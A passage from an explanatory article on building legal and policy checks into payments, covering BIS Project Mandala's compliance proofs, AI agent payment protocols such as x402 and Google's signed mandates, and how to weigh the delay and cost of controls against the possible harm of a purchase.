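One test case was a loan from a company in Singapore to one in Malaysia. Malaysian companies need their central bank's approval before their foreign-currency borrowing from unrelated foreign lenders exceeds 100 million ringgit. The Malaysian bank now typically asks the borrower for a declaration or approval letter after the transfer request arrives, and returns the money if approval is missing. With Mandala, the central bank's node confirms the approval before the money leaves Singapore. The other case was a South Korean company's purchase of unlisted debt from an Australian company, which can trigger reporting duties at $5,000 and $100,000.

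Both cases worked in test environments. For the loan, the project attached the proofs to an experimental digital currency for banks, and the program controlling the transfer required a valid set of proofs. For the debt purchase, two test banks used a simulator belonging to Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The payment message carried an identifier that the receiving bank used to find the proofs.

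These tests show that the parts fit together, but not how often the system would approve a forbidden payment. BIS acknowledges that it needs more analysis to know whether compliance costs would fall. The project chose rules that software can express as numbers or list entries. It left out the ownership of companies, identity checks on new customers, most cybersecurity questions and legal liability. A system with the same scope could check the German firm's name, but not who owns the firm or whether it may export the contact file.

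Mandala also shows how combined mechanisms can share an error. If a bank employee enters a loan as some other type of transaction, the rules engine may never retrieve the borrowing limit. Every proof could then be valid even though the one for the borrowing limit is missing. BIS asks who would be liable if outdated information in one bank's node led another bank to apply the wrong rules.

BIS expects fewer payments to fail, because the checks come before the money moves. Banks may also verify each other's proofs instead of repeating the checks. Skipping the second check loses little if both banks would have searched the same list with the same software. But a receiving bank that knows local names and companies might have caught a match that the sending bank missed. Under Mandala, the receiving bank may still run its own sanctions check, and it probably should for large payments.

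A second phase began in November 2025. According to BIS's *Project Mandala* page, its aims include measuring the benefits empirically and covering more kinds of transactions. The central banks of France, India, Kuwait and the Philippines are now partners, alongside those of Australia, Malaysia and Singapore. The Bank of Korea is not on the new list.

### What agent-payment services enforce

Commercial services for agent payments check a narrower set of facts, chiefly who authorised a payment, its amount and its recipient. Under x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price and payment details. The agent's software signs a payment for that amount to that recipient, and the website supplies the page or file once the payment is verified. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates. Users who are present can sign the exact basket and price, and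 users who will be absent can sign conditions such as a maximum price. In the same year, Visa and Mastercard launched services that help merchants or banks recognise approved agents.

For the contact file, these services could show that the retailer had authorised a payment of up to $50,000, but none was designed to determine whether the people in the file had agreed to its sale. A mandate, like the manager's approval, could be used as evidence against the retailer.

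Researchers have begun to test stricter enforcement on the same payment routes. *Computational Jurisprudence*, since published in the journal *Future Internet*, measures three parts of its design, with five runs of each on two platforms. The first test compares checking an agent's credential locally with asking a central policy server. The second adds enforcement to an x402 payment. The third tests revocation using an accumulator, a short cryptographic value that stands for a whole set of credentials. The article presents this work as a partial evaluation, not a test of a fully implemented system. Its proof that delegated authority can only shrink applies to restrictions that must all hold at once, and it gives a counterexample outside that group. A company that writes more complicated restrictions would have to verify separately that they can't widen an agent's authority.

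### Too slow, costly and rigid?

The full procedure would be too burdensome for an ordinary purchase. A marketplace that required three signatures and a day's wait to buy a $40 stock photo would lose customers.

The cryptography adds little to the procedure's total delay. Donno and colleagues measured a median of 5.11 milliseconds for the security checks on a delegated request, which took up 3.87 kilobytes. Ten such requests in sequence would take about 51 milliseconds. Their benchmark ran locally, so it didn't include long-distance network delay, and a message from Singapore to New York and back usually takes more than 200 milliseconds. A person might take three minutes to review an order, and the hold lasts 24 hours.

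Das similarly distinguishes slow work that can happen in advance, such as interpreting a law and turning it into a rule, from checks that must happen just before the action. Those checks need to cover only what may have changed, such as the approval, the recipient and whether anyone has revoked the permission. The software can run independent checks at the same time. Das gives no general figure for the delay and recommends that developers report each stage separately, so that time spent waiting for a person doesn't count as software delay. That is sensible, although the total delay may matter more to a customer waiting for an order.

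Cost is a stronger objection. If an hour of a lawyer's time and two shorter reviews cost $300, they add about 0.6% to the price of the contact file but cost more than seven times as much as the stock photo. Combining the mechanisms can also delay lawful purchases. Suppose settlement requires five services to respond, each is available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. All five are then available about 99.5% of the time, so roughly five in every 1,000 lawful purchases would have to wait for a repair.

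The best reply is to match the controls to the possible harm. Das limits the proposal in this way, intending it for defence, critical infrastructure, space systems and comparably serious uses. For low-consequence uses, the draft accepts that enforcement of this kind would be disproportionate. A marketing list sits awkwardly within that scope, although the draft's suggested order of adoption starts with payments and data exports. The retailer could divide its purchases like this:

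| Purchase | Controls |
|---|---|
| A $40 stock photo | Fixed checks of the price, the running total and the payee, plus a log entry |
| $48,000 of office furniture | The same checks, plus a manager's approval and a 24-hour hold |
| The $48,000 contact file | All of these, plus the export review, all three companies' shares and signed receipts |

The furniture and the contact file cost the same, but the retailer can return only the furniture. Some controls must apply even to the photo, because American sanctions law has no general exemption for small payments. Most of these controls are list checks that software can run at low cost.

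Sorting purchases by consequence adds a decision that can go wrong. If the software relies on the seller's label, a contact file marked as company data might get the same controls as the furniture, and the export review would never begin. The retailer should choose the controls using facts that the seller doesn't supply. For instance, it could put every data file purchase in the strictest group until someone who works for it has looked at a sample.
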